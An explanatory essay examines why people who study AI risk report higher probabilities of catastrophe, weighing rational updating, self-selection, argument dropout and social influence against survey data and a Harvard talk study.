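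If a hundred people took such trips on separate rivers, about eighty of them would become more worried. Their median estimate would rise from 8% to 10%, while their mean would stay at about 8%. A rise in the median, or a majority becoming more worried, can therefore happen even when everyone reasons perfectly. This matters for the ESPAI's gap between 9% and 5%, which is a difference between medians.

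Without some special structure of this kind, a person should usually expect evidence to move her towards what she already thinks is true. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% thinks it will probably not happen, so she should normally expect to become less worried over time. If she expects to become more worried, her present estimate may be too low.

Even a group's mean estimate can rise without anyone having been incoherent. People who study AI risk read many of the same arguments, so if these turn out to be better than outsiders had expected, most readers will raise their estimates together. Someone breaks the rule only if she knows about this rise in advance, thinks the arguments justify it, and still doesn't raise her own estimate before reading them.

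### Whether the rule applies to real people

People do not have a considered probability for every question before they study it. Carlsmith imagines someone who, when pressed for the chance that the next US president will be a potato, says one in 10<sup>50</sup>, and a second later says one in 10<sup>40</sup>. It would be silly to accuse them of becoming ten billion times as confident without evidence, because neither number was a considered estimate. If some survey answers of 5% are not considered estimates either, studying the question would give those respondents their first real estimate.

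Carlsmith thinks his 5% estimate was too low, even though he had written a report on the subject. He had given the relevant systems a 65% chance of existing by 2070, so his estimate implied a risk of only about 8% if they did. When he imagined facing machines that outdid humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant. By the rule, he should have thought it less than 50% likely that he would soon double his estimate, but he did double it. Worrying evidence since then may justify the change, but he also thinks he may just have been wrong.

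He suspects that dangers people haven't yet seen don't feel real to them. Suppose someone is 80% sure that GPT-6, still a future model when he wrote, will be "scary smart". They put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, for an overall estimate of 18%. But if seeing such a model would actually raise that 20% to 50%, their overall estimate should already be 42%.

Incoherence can explain why an estimate moves a long way on little evidence, but not why it moves upwards. First guesses can be too high as easily as too low, and someone whose idea of AI comes from films might well start too high. Estimates would rise predictably only if first guesses were biased low, for example by the feeling of unreality that Carlsmith describes. His main evidence for this bias in the case of AI is his own experience, and other people may have the opposite experience.

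Another reply is that people grasp arguments slowly. Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who immediately sees everything that follows from what she knows, but nobody does. A reader might accept each of Carlsmith's steps on a first reading but take months to understand how they fit together. Her estimate could change in that time even if she learned no new facts about AI.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because a version of the rule also holds for reasoners who learn by thinking longer. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) treats a reasoner's probability for a mathematical statement as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The prices must not allow any efficient trading strategy to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Soares, who gave the talk at Harvard, is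 one of the paper's five authors.

From this requirement they prove that, in the long run, the reasoner's probability for a statement *φ* matches the probability it expects to give after more thought:

P<sub>now</sub>(*φ*) ≈ E<sub>now</sub>[P<sub>later</sub>(*φ*)].

Roughly, if more thought predictably raised prices, a trader could keep buying early and selling late. The result holds only in the limit, which such a reasoner may approach very slowly, and it concerns statements in a formal language. It therefore doesn't show that a newcomer is irrational if an argument unexpectedly seems stronger to her on the fifth reading than on the first. But if she has heard that this happens to most people who study AI risk, she can allow for it now.

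She might also doubt that her later estimate would be better than her present one. Briggs (2009) shows in *Distorted Reflection* that the rule applies only to people who are certain they will respond correctly to true evidence. Someone about to take a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms should not raise her confidence in advance that she can fly. Carlsmith gives the everyday example of a person with a flying phobia who knows a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane. He generally trusts his future self on AI because he will have seen more by then, but he calls this a judgment call.

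One of Briggs's examples closely resembles the situation of someone considering a course on AI risk. In it, an agnostic is thinking of enrolling at a university where the professors believe that people may choose their beliefs. She is 90% confident that the environment would turn her into a theist. She should become more confident in God's existence today if she expects the university to teach her to recognise evidence she now misses, but not if she expects it to ruin her standards.

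A predicted change of mind still deserves some weight if you only mildly distrust it. Briggs also imagines a magician, Persi, who is so eloquent that he will convince you he knows how a fair coin landed, whether or not he does. You are 90% sure that he knows. If he reports heads, you will become certain of heads, although the evidence supports only 95% confidence, which is the 90% chance that he knows plus a 5% chance that he guessed correctly. Persi makes you overconfident by only five percentage points, and his report is still very informative.

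Briggs's general formula subtracts this expected overconfidence. If a person learns that her later estimate will be *r*, her estimate now should be *r* − *D*, where *D* is how far she expects *r* to exceed what the evidence supports.

With this correction, the person at 5% can keep her estimate and still think it 70% likely that a year of study would take her to 10%, provided she thinks 10% would be too high by some amount *D*. If the evidence would justify an estimate of zero in the other 30% of cases, then 0.7 × (10% − *D*) must equal 5%, so *D* is about 2.9 percentage points. If it would justify 3% in those cases, *D* is about 4.1 points. She can therefore stay at 5% only if she believes that study would probably leave her with an estimate at least 40% higher than the evidence supports.

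## The case that the already worried choose to study the subject

Self-selection can produce a large gap in estimates even when many worried people stay away from the subject and some unworried people take it up. Suppose that nobody changes their mind, and that 200 people out of 1,000 put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the other 800 put it at 2%. Half of the more worried group and a tenth of the less worried group study AI risk. The 180 people who study it, 100 from the first group and 80 from the second, have an average estimate of 12%. The 820 who don't study it average about 4%. The medians are further apart, at 20% and 2%.

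Repeated selection can also look like a learning curve. Suppose 100 students put the probability of catastrophe at 20% and 80 put it at 2%. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second go on to advanced study, the 58 who remain average 17.5%. Another round at the same rates raises the average to about 19%. A plot of the average against years of study would climb and then level off, as it might if people learned a lot at first and less later.

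Worry would only have to make people slightly more inclined to think about AI risk to produce the gap among AI researchers in the 2023 ESPAI, a possibility Grace and colleagues raise themselves. If the two suspect figures are swapped and people who had thought a moderate amount about the subject are left out, 68% of researchers with high estimates had thought a lot about it, compared with 62% of those with lower estimates. The commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* who drew the comparison with philosophers of religion also suspected some such selection in the AI Impacts surveys, though less than among people whose job is long-term AI safety.

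Self-selection cannot explain everything, however. In the example, it cannot raise the average above 20%, because nobody started with a higher estimate. It could explain a group of specialists who are almost certain of catastrophe only if they were already almost certain when they began studying the subject.

People also don't choose a career by their probability estimate alone. A 2% chance of extinction is enough to justify a career for someone who thinks the work could reduce it, while someone at 99% may think the work is pointless. The safety researcher Rohin Shah was a PhD student in August 2019, when he guessed in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* that there was roughly a 90% chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against humans, even without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future. He expected AI to develop gradually enough for researchers to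 notice problems and fix them. In a later interview with Wiblin, he still expected safety research largely to keep pace if AI began to speed up its own development. His 2019 guess leaves about a 10% chance of extinction by that route, so even an optimist among safety researchers would count as worried in the ESPAI comparison.

### People who leave partway through the argument

The economist Philip Trammell described a kind of selection that continues after people start studying. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes the core of Trammell's essay of the same name.

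Trammell imagines people hearing a first round of arguments for an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money, or that Sikhism is true. How convincing each person finds the arguments depends on the arguments' true strength plus a random error. People who find them too weak drop the subject. The others tell a believer their remaining doubts, the believer replies with a second round of arguments, and the process repeats.

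Only people who find the early arguments convincing go on to hear the later ones, so after a few rounds of argument, most of the people still listening believe the claim. Trammell argues that most people picked at random and made to listen to the end would not be persuaded.

Suppose the argument for AI risk has ten necessary steps, 90% of the people who hear each step accept it, and those who reject a step stop there. Of 1,000 people who start, 387 reach the tenth step and 349 accept it. So 90% of those who hear the whole argument believe it, compared with 35% of everyone who started.

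Trammell finds another consequence more disturbing. The sceptics in this example leave at ten different steps, and nine out of ten people who hear any given step accept it. So believers can truthfully say about any sceptic that almost everyone who has considered that person's objection thinks it is wrong, even though sceptics outnumber believers almost two to one.

The table below shows what happens if the steps are weaker or stronger, assuming that accepting one step doesn't make a person more likely to accept the next.

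| People who accept each step | Believers among those who hear all ten steps | Believers if everyone had to hear all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 95% | 60% |

Agreement among the people who reach the end is high in every row, including the one where almost nine out of ten people would reject the case. An outsider would learn much more from the number of people who left along the way, but a poll of specialists leaves those people out.

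The example depends on people accepting or rejecting each step outright. Someone who gives each of ten necessary steps a 90% probability should put the conclusion at only 35%. Carlsmith multiplied his six probabilities this way and got 5%. Trammell's argument is therefore most damaging to confident believers, who treat each step as settled once they have accepted it. But it also applies to moderate estimates, because readers whose own result is close to zero are still the most likely to leave the subject.

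Real people don't hear arguments in a fixed order, but this probably matters little. Charlie Steiner, a commenter on Noosphere89's post, imagined people sampling all the arguments at different rates and eventually getting fed up with the whole subject. He thought the outcome would be much the same.

The first step may matter more than the others. Another writer, 1a3orn, whom Noosphere89 quotes in the comments, compares the process to advance-fee scams, where an implausible story puts off everyone except the people most likely to pay. People who accept a far-fetched opening may be easier to convince of the rest, so a movement with a weak opening will face fewer objections later, whether or not anyone intended this. Carlsmith laughed when he first heard about AI risk in 2013, and others who laughed may never have returned to the subject. The opening sounds less far-fetched as AI systems become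 more capable, so people who take up the subject now should be less unusual as a group than those who did in 2013.

The LessWrong user Raemon defended the believers in the comments. Raemon was slow to accept the arguments for AI risk because a clever arguer might have made a false conclusion look convincing. Over four years, Raemon read replies by critics, including the economist Robin Hanson, and concluded that they had not understood or addressed the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that poor criticism of a claim is evidence for it, but only limited evidence.

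Trammell's process would produce poor criticism even if the claim were false, because a critic who stops at the third step of the argument has no reason to master the other seven. Criticism from people who have studied the whole case is a better test of the claim. Raemon, who has since come across some critics who addressed most of the real points, still thinks the risk is extreme.

Such critics used to be rare. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) notes that very few sceptical experts had set out point by point where they disagreed. Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had done more of this than almost anyone, and he belonged to the community that took the risk seriously. He found the classic arguments quite convincing at first but later came to doubt several of them, including the argument that AI systems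 will probably seek power because most possible goals would lead them to. Garfinkel points out that most ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, yet nobody expects to fly in such a plane, because engineers don't choose designs at random.

Garfinkel, in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, added that many others in the community had also grown more sceptical of the classic arguments over the previous two or three years. They had stayed in the field while rejecting some steps in those arguments, which Trammell's process doesn't allow for. Garfinkel still thought AI was among the best things to work on, partly because he found some of the newer arguments plausible.

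### Why people stay away

People who study AI risk can be self-selected in two ways. Some people may avoid the subject because they dislike speculation or are busy with something else. They have never heard the arguments, so their absence is no evidence against those arguments. Others may read the main arguments, find them weak and move on. Their judgment is evidence about the arguments, but a survey that equates long study with knowledge will largely miss it.

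In the example of 1,000 people, the average estimate among informed people depends on whether the 820 who stayed away had looked at the arguments. If none of them had, only the 180 students are informed, and their average is 12%. If all 820 had read the arguments and found them unconvincing, everyone is informed, and the average is 5.6%.

The judgment of someone who stops studying the case for AI catastrophe early deserves more weight if every step in the case is necessary, because one sound objection then defeats it. Someone who stops at the second of ten steps needs to have heard the best reply to her objection, but not the remaining eight steps. If there are several independent routes to catastrophe, her objection may rule out only one of them.

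Someone might start with a high estimate because of experience as well as temperament. A person who has spent years finding flaws in software may reasonably expect powerful AI systems to have dangerous flaws too. If many people with such experience go on to study AI risk, self-selection explains why specialists are more worried than other people, but their worry may still be well founded.

Some people study the arguments and never reach a verdict. In *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, a data scientist in Finland describes how she set out to form an opinion, worked through various arguments and materials, and still felt she had no coherent view. When a survey asks for a probability, someone in her position can only skip the question or make up a number.

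Dietterich's refusal to answer the ESPAI had a precedent. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a survey that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran more than a decade earlier. One conference speaker they invited refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and called any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided. To check for bias, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents to take part. Only three did, and all three expected human-level AI earlier than the average of their group. Their answers give no sign that sceptics were missing from the survey, but three people are too few to rule it out, and the firmest sceptics were probably the hardest to persuade.

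People can also drop out partway through a survey. Only 87 of Field's 111 participants reached the final third of the questionnaire, which followed a section that showed some of them arguments about AI safety. Some of those who dropped out may simply have run out of time.

### Selection among risks

In a short forum post under the name bgarfinkel, Garfinkel argues that people who study several possible catastrophes may end up most worried about the ones that are hardest to analyse. He thinks it is often reasonable for people who first hear of a possible threat to human survival to give it something like a 10% chance of leading to existential disaster by default. If they could then get a much clearer picture, there would be about a 90% chance that they would become less worried.

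Climate researchers can draw on tested models and on records of how species coped with past changes in temperature. Garfinkel writes that researchers studying AI that pursues the wrong goals have had to rely on loose analogies, abstract arguments and the behaviour of present systems, which may be very different from future ones. Study therefore removes much of the initial worry about climate change as an existential risk, but not the worry about AI. Garfinkel doesn't consider this irrational. A person can expect that understanding a risk more clearly would be reassuring and still worry most about the risk that nobody understands clearly.

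The same argument supports the self-selection explanation, because if the evidence can't move people very far, their differences after years of study will mostly reflect where they started. Garfinkel has the impression that some people start with an estimate near 50% and want evidence that AI will *not* kill everyone, while others, including him, start low and need arguments to raise their estimate.

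A forum comment titled *In group “consensus” could just be selection effects* warns that selection is especially dangerous when the arguments are qualitative. Like-minded people can learn from an experiment that they are wrong, but they seldom learn it from an abstract argument they all find plausible. The commenter's examples include the classic arguments that AI systems will seek power and claims about what current AI agents can do. Researchers can test the claims about current agents, so selection should distort opinion about those less.

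### Who looks for arguments

Sempere thinks the arguments a newcomer finds are themselves one-sided. He writes in his essay that a small, intelligent community has spent a lot of time producing convincing arguments about the dangers of advanced AI, while no community has put the same effort into finding counterarguments.

The essay quotes a fellow member of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, who compares the debate over AI risk to Christian apologetics. Far more people work full time defending Christianity than attacking it, so a fair-minded reader will often find the defenders better prepared. Similarly, someone who thinks the risk from AI is one in a million is unlikely to spend years arguing that it is low. If asked for an objection, this person will probably give one that specialists can easily answer, even if years of work might make it as strong as the specialists' own case.

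The same colleague admits this doesn't show the specialists are wrong. Defenders of evolution have also compiled long lists of answers to creationists. Sempere put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10%. He uses the argument against estimates of 70% or 80%, and says experiments or proofs would still change his mind.

Rob Bensinger, who worked on research communications at MIRI, replied in the comments that selection was a real but minor factor. He thought people had probably spent more effort in total on arguments against the risk, although much of it was shallow, aimed at winning a casual conversation or writing an opinion piece. Machine-learning researchers far outnumber people who study existential risk from AI, and many of them would be glad to show that their work is safe. Bensinger also said that a large number of arguments for the risk doesn't prove that the search was biased,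 since people would also find many such arguments if the danger were real.

MIRI's history, as Bensinger tells it, doesn't fit self-selection either. Its founders wanted to bring about advanced AI as quickly as possible, and Yudkowsky became worried only after he examined his assumption that it would go well.

One of Bensinger's replies is that unequal effort matters less as a debate gets older. Suppose there are 20 good arguments on each side, and each year a researcher spends on one side uncovers a tenth of that side's undiscovered arguments. After ten years of work for the first side and one for the second, readers will find about 13 arguments for the first and 2 for the second. After 300 years of work for the first and 30 for the second, they will find about 20 and 19, even though the first side has still done ten times as much work.

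How well this applies to AI depends on whether the supply of arguments is fixed. It isn't entirely fixed, because new systems keep prompting new arguments, and researchers who look mainly for alarming behaviour will mainly find that. Sempere also noted that Bensinger was paid to present MIRI's case, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anyone to oppose it. He wasn't accusing anyone of dishonesty, and remarked that medieval theologians produced many proofs of God's existence without any conspiracy.

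Some people have deliberately looked for reassuring arguments. AI Impacts began its interview with Shah by saying it was particularly interested in sceptical arguments and in reasons why AI might be safe by default, but Shah was a safety researcher. Sempere's colleague thought it telling that people named Shah and Garfinkel as the sceptics, when both still considered AI a very big deal.

### Selection towards lower estimates

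When worried people move into AI safety, they also lower the average estimate among the people they leave behind. In the example of 1,000 people, the average estimate was 5.6% before anyone took up the subject, but only about 4% among those who stayed away. Comparing the two groups therefore overstates the worry of informed people and understates the worry of people in general.

Self-selection may have lowered the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk in the 2022 study. A forecaster who became convinced that the risk was high might have left general forecasting to work on AI safety. But such departures probably explain little of the gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts, because the superforecasters' 0.38% is a median. If the 10 most worried of 100 forecasters leave, the median moves down by only five places in the ranking. A large share of all forecasters would probably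 have had to leave to lower the median from the AI experts' 3% to 0.38%.

Worried people may also leave AI research or never enter it, since someone who thinks advanced AI has a good chance of killing everyone has a reason not to build it. Kestin and Soares suggest that this selection could make AI researchers' estimates too low. They add that researchers' intuitions about how easily they can make AI safe could do the same, while knowledge of the technical difficulties could have the opposite effect. ESPAI respondents with twenty or more years in their field gave lower estimates, which is consistent with worried people leaving. The difference could also be generational, since those respondents chose their careers when few people talked about the danger.

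Some of the most alarming arguments may also go unpublished. The most convincing way to show that dangerous AI is easy to build would be to explain how to build it, and a person who feared the result would keep quiet. The published arguments would then be more reassuring than the full set. But readers can't tell how many unpublished arguments exist or whether any would survive criticism, so the possibility gives them little reason to raise their own estimates.

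## The case that people absorb the views of those around them

People who choose to study AI risk usually do so alongside others who study it. Ahmed and colleagues describe a typical path in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). A computer science student joins a group that reads *Superintelligence*, follows online forums about doing the most good, decides to work on risks from AI, and takes a job building language models while reading safety papers on the same forums. By then the student has read a great deal, but also has friends, advisers and colleagues who mostly think the danger is serious. A survey that asks how much someone has thought about AI risk can't separate the effect of the reading from the influence of these people.

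According to the socialization explanation, much of the rise in people's estimates comes from the influence of those around them, so estimates should track a person's group more closely than their reading. This can happen even when everyone is honest and the arguments are good.

### Trust and the comfort of agreement

A newcomer can't easily judge whether to give Carlsmith's third step a probability of 40% or 10%, so they would naturally ask what experienced people think. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites Ahmed and colleagues as finding that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation.

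People may not know, or may not admit, how much they defer. In October 2022, Sam Clarke asked forum users whose views they relied on about when advanced AI would arrive, and reported the answers in *Deference on AI timelines survey results*. Of the 91 who answered, more than he had expected said they relied on their own. A commenter suspected that some disliked admitting they had no independent view. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke suggested that discussions of p(doom) would also benefit from more openness about deference.

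Hidden deference can make a group seem to have more evidence than it has. Suppose one respected researcher estimates a 30% chance of catastrophe, and nine colleagues independently arrive at 5%. The average is 7.5%. If the nine then move halfway towards the researcher's estimate, to 17.5%, the average rises to almost 19%. A newcomer who asks all ten will hear nothing below 17.5%, although nobody has found a new argument. A contributor to *Broad timelines* tries to avoid such "deference cascades" by stating probabilities closer to an independent view, but finds it hard to separate that view from other people's after talking to so many of them.

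If trust explains the rise, a newcomer's estimate should change when a mentor's does, even if the reading list stays the same. Two students who read the same papers under different mentors should also end up with different estimates.

Agreement is also more comfortable than disagreement. Sempere writes in his essay that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the AI safety community lives, often become more worried about AI. He suspects that leading figures there treat arguments for high risk as the rational ones, which gives newcomers a social reason to find them convincing. In his own circle, he felt pressure to accept outright Soares's objection that methods like Carlsmith's are biased, though he wanted to give it only some weight.

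Sempere particularly distrusts events that take people out of their normal lives for long periods, because isolation makes them receptive to strange ideas "whether they are right or wrong". He had taken part in a rationality camp for young people connected to the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that runs workshops on reasoning. He quotes a former co-founder of the center, who said that its workshops had a usually hidden aim of making people scared about AI risk. Bensinger replied that he had heard conflicting accounts, and that neither of the two workshops he attended had seemed dishonest to him.

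The effect of moving is a promising test because the main arguments are online and the same in Ohio as in Berkeley. But people may move because they are already becoming more worried, and a new job may give them more time to read. Sempere also reports an impression rather than data. He says he was largely reacting to views from 2016 to 2019 that perhaps nobody still holds, and that his experience of the camp may not generalise.

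Bensinger accepted that social pressure distorts judgment in the community, but thought it does so more elsewhere, in the opposite direction. The idea of AI killing everyone sounded like science fiction to him too, and he needed time and people to talk to before he could weigh it properly. If he is right, even patient discussion among well-read sceptics should make many newcomers more worried, whereas Sempere's account implies it would make them less worried.

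### Money, status and distance from critics

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a December 2025 article by Celia Ford, describes how closely work, money and friendship overlap in the field. Many organisations depend on donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible with limited resources. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is also Transformer's main funder and has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Ford adds that researchers often live with, date and befriend others in the field, including employees of the AI companies whose work worries them.

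Someone working in AI safety who came to think the risk was negligible might lose their career and strain some friendships. If these incentives influence people's estimates, the estimates should tend to rise after people take a safety job and fall after they leave it, even though they still remember the arguments. But incentives don't explain extreme estimates well, because a moderate risk is enough to justify a grant.

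Isolation from critics could raise estimates even among people who don't care about money or approval. Ford reports that safety researchers often publish on the forum LessWrong instead of going through peer review. To join its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, they must earn "significant trust" from existing members. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual venues. A common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. If isolation raises estimates, people who work alongside informed critics should be less worried than people who have read the same papers but work only with people who agree with them.

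Readers of Transformer objected in the comments that the critique was "a few years out of date". One pointed out that training programmes now recruit widely, including through LinkedIn advertisements, and that safety researchers work in companies, universities, start-ups and government institutes, and doubted that academia was any less insular. Funding has also changed, with government money overtaking philanthropy around 2023, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*.

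These replies work better as a defence of the field today than as an explanation of its veterans' views. The people who have studied AI risk longest joined when the community was smaller and had fewer donors. If socialization shaped their estimates, wider recruitment in 2025 came too late to prevent it.

Members of the community have made the same complaint. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 article in the magazine Transformer, cites a survey of 17 prominent safety experts about the community's mistakes. Their main complaints included "overly theoretical argumentation" and "being too insular". *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), also based on interviews with 17 safety experts, found more opposition to the field's standard views than the interviewer had expected.

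### Disagreement inside the community

If newcomers gradually adopted the community's typical estimate, experienced members should give similar numbers, but in three surveys they did not. Two of the surveys are from 2021 and are now mainly of historical interest, because AI systems and the field have changed so much since. The third, from February 2026, covers 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field.

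| Survey | Respondents | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 | A drastically worse future because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | 40% |
| Clarke and colleagues, 2021 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, including deliberate misuse | 10% | 23% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | 59 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with no cause specified | 25% | 34% |

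Bensinger's respondents disagreed about the probability of catastrophe, with one answering 2% and another 96%. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke et al., 2021) also found considerable disagreement about which kinds of catastrophe were most likely.

In Bensinger's results, the five respondents who said they worked at MIRI averaged 80%, while those who named another employer averaged 28%. Before Bensinger published the results, a commenter on *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey* had guessed that MIRI staff would average 40% on the survey's other question and everyone else 7%. So an outsider could predict the direction of the gap from where people worked.

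This is what one would expect if people adopt the estimates of those around them, since all these researchers had access to much the same literature. But MIRI may hire people who already agree with it, and its staff may know its arguments better than others do. Bensinger asked each person only once, so the survey can't show whether MIRI's staff became more worried before or after joining.

The five MIRI staff who responded account for only part of the difference between the two 2021 surveys. Without them, Bensinger's average falls from 40% to 35%, still well above the 23% that Clarke and colleagues found for a broader set of catastrophes. Bensinger suggested that some respondents might have given higher answers because they knew he worked at MIRI and that he thought the risk was high. The format of the other survey may have led people towards low answers, since its multiple-choice list had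 fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. If either suggestion is right, even specialists' estimates depend partly on who runs the survey or how it presents the possible answers.

People can also misjudge what their own community believes. In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to an outcome much like the one in his other question. Only 11 of the 19 who responded did so. He thought opinions had probably shifted since he made the prediction, but he also took the result as a reason to doubt it. A newcomer who adopts what insiders think the group believes could end up more worried than most of its members.

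In the 2026 survey, the middle half of answers ran from 14% to 50%, a span of 36 percentage points, compared with 19 among AI researchers on the ESPAI's broadest question. But the summit attendees were closer together by ratio. The top of their middle range was about 3.6 times the bottom, compared with at least 4.8 times for the ESPAI respondents, whose median was 5% and whose range therefore began at 5% or lower. Whether the leaders of the field disagree more than other AI researchers depends on whether disagreement is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. The two questions also covered different events.

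Nobody in the published summit results gave an estimate below 5%. The community may tolerate almost any estimate above some minimum, or people with lower estimates may not have been invited. One critic complained that the organisers had chosen attendees partly for their agreement with a particular cluster of views, and had encouraged them to read memos by prominent members before taking the poll. An organiser agreed that this had some effect but thought it was smaller than the critic implied, since many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

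The wide spread of estimates counts against strong pressure towards a single number, but not against a general upward push. If joining the community doubled the odds each person assigned to catastrophe, someone at 5% would move to 9.5%, and someone at 50% would move to 67%. Both would be more worried, but they would still disagree widely.

Socialization should also spread views that have little to do with the probability of catastrophe. Field asked experts whether some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare that people should care about. Safety researchers' agreement averaged 4.29 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.29 among academics and 3.21 in industry. An argument that AI might kill everyone gives a reader little reason to change their mind about AI welfare, so the gap fits the idea that people absorb a whole outlook from those around them. The gap could also arise because people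 with this outlook choose safety work. Field's group of safety researchers was also very small.

### When following others is reasonable

Adopting other people's views can be a sensible way to learn. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had long worried more about climate change than about AI, but he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed and that he had thought much less about AI. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he agreed to advise a new institute on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he should be, and decided it was time to think about it seriously. He treated their disagreement as a reason to study the question rather than simply adopting their answer.

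Someone with less time to study AI risk may reasonably move part of the way towards the specialists' estimates. An 80,000 Hours staff member, replying to Sempere in a personal capacity, described deferring "at a discount" to people who know a lot about AI and think the risk is high. The staff member applied the discount partly because of concerns like Sempere's, and arrived at an estimate of about 5%.

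Deferring to a specialist may improve a person's own estimate, but it gives others no independent evidence. An outsider who counts the specialist and those who deferred as separate opinions counts the same judgment several times.

### Pressure towards lower estimates

Researchers outside the AI safety community also want to keep their colleagues' respect. Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed work on alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. A young machine-learning researcher among such colleagues could easily learn to dismiss the subject without hearing the arguments.

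Company employees may face a similar pressure. A former OpenAI researcher told Ford that claims about how good AI would be had to meet "a much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press "to sound sensible", but express fear in private. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his post. If he is right, some people at AI companies give lower estimates in public than they believe.

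Even people within the AI safety community sometimes give outsiders lower probabilities. One commenter on Bensinger's survey noticed that they had unintentionally been giving unusually low probabilities of transformative AI arriving soon when talking to people who might find high ones off-putting.

Mainstream norms now seem to be changing. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This suggests that researchers now risk less by admitting to worry than they once did, though support for a slowdown doesn't measure how likely they think a catastrophe is. If fear of ridicule was keeping mainstream estimates down, they should now rise even among researchers who have read nothing new about the risk, although rapid progress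 in AI could have the same effect.

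## Do estimates change after a talk, a reading or a conversation?

If self-selection explained the whole gap, hearing the case for catastrophe would barely change people's estimates. Researchers have tested this, or something close to it, with a lecture, headlines, short articles, hour-long interviews and a summer course. In most of these studies people became somewhat more worried, but the largest change in stated probability was in an audience that had chosen to hear the argument.

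### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares held their event on 11 March 2026 and advertised it mainly to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and to the Harvard Book Store's mailing list. About 180 people came. Of the 89 who filled in both forms, half worked outside academia, 15% had retired, and only four were undergraduates.

These people were already worried when they arrived. They chose from seven probability ranges on the form, and the median answer rose from 40–60% beforehand to 60–80% afterwards. If each range counts as its midpoint, the median rose from 50% to 70% and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%.

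Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one. The mean is a better measure of the size of the change than the median, which rose by 20 points because it could only stay the same or move by a whole range. Someone whose estimate rose from 59% to 61% counts as having risen by 20 points, while someone who went from 41% to 59% counts as unchanged. These errors tend to cancel out in a mean.

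The rises are unlikely to be due to chance. If rises and falls were equally likely, there would be less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing at least 29 rises in 35 changes. Other explanations, such as selective dropout, are harder to rule out. Forty people filled in only the first form, and some may have left because the talk didn't impress them. But even if none of those forty changed their estimates, the mean rise among everyone who filled in the first form would be about 4.4 points.

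Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just listened to the speaker may have felt pressure to report a higher number. Anonymous polling reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. The poll also had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing the talk.

Soares spoke at the event and co-wrote both the book it was about and the study. The results are simple counts, so his stake in them is less a concern for their accuracy than for whether they get published, since a speaker is more likely to write up an evening that went well.

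The audience's mean confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people whose estimates rose tended to gain more confidence (a correlation of 0.29). Kestin and Soares take this as further evidence that people had really changed their beliefs. They may be right, but a one-sided speech can also leave listeners more worried and more certain, so the rise in confidence doesn't show whether people learned something or were merely persuaded.

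### Newcomers and experts in the same hall

The people who had heard least about AI risk changed their estimates most.

| Prior familiarity | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Mean change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The one person who had heard nothing about the subject also gave a higher answer afterwards. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answer.

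The learning explanation predicts this pattern, and it may also account for the two experts who became less worried. During the conversation, Kestin asked whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human data. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate such points. This is only a guess, because it is based on two people.

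Socialization would produce much the same pattern, because a newcomer without settled views has more reason than an expert to defer to a confident specialist on a stage. Asking about familiarity late could also have produced part of the pattern, since people who had just changed their minds might have decided that they had known very little before.

Before the event, people who had heard more about the subject did not give significantly higher estimates. In a sample of 89, a correlation has to reach about 0.21 to be significant, so the comparison could easily have missed one as small as the 0.07 estimated for AI researchers, but would probably have detected a strong one. After the event, people with less prior exposure tended to give higher estimates (correlation −0.25).

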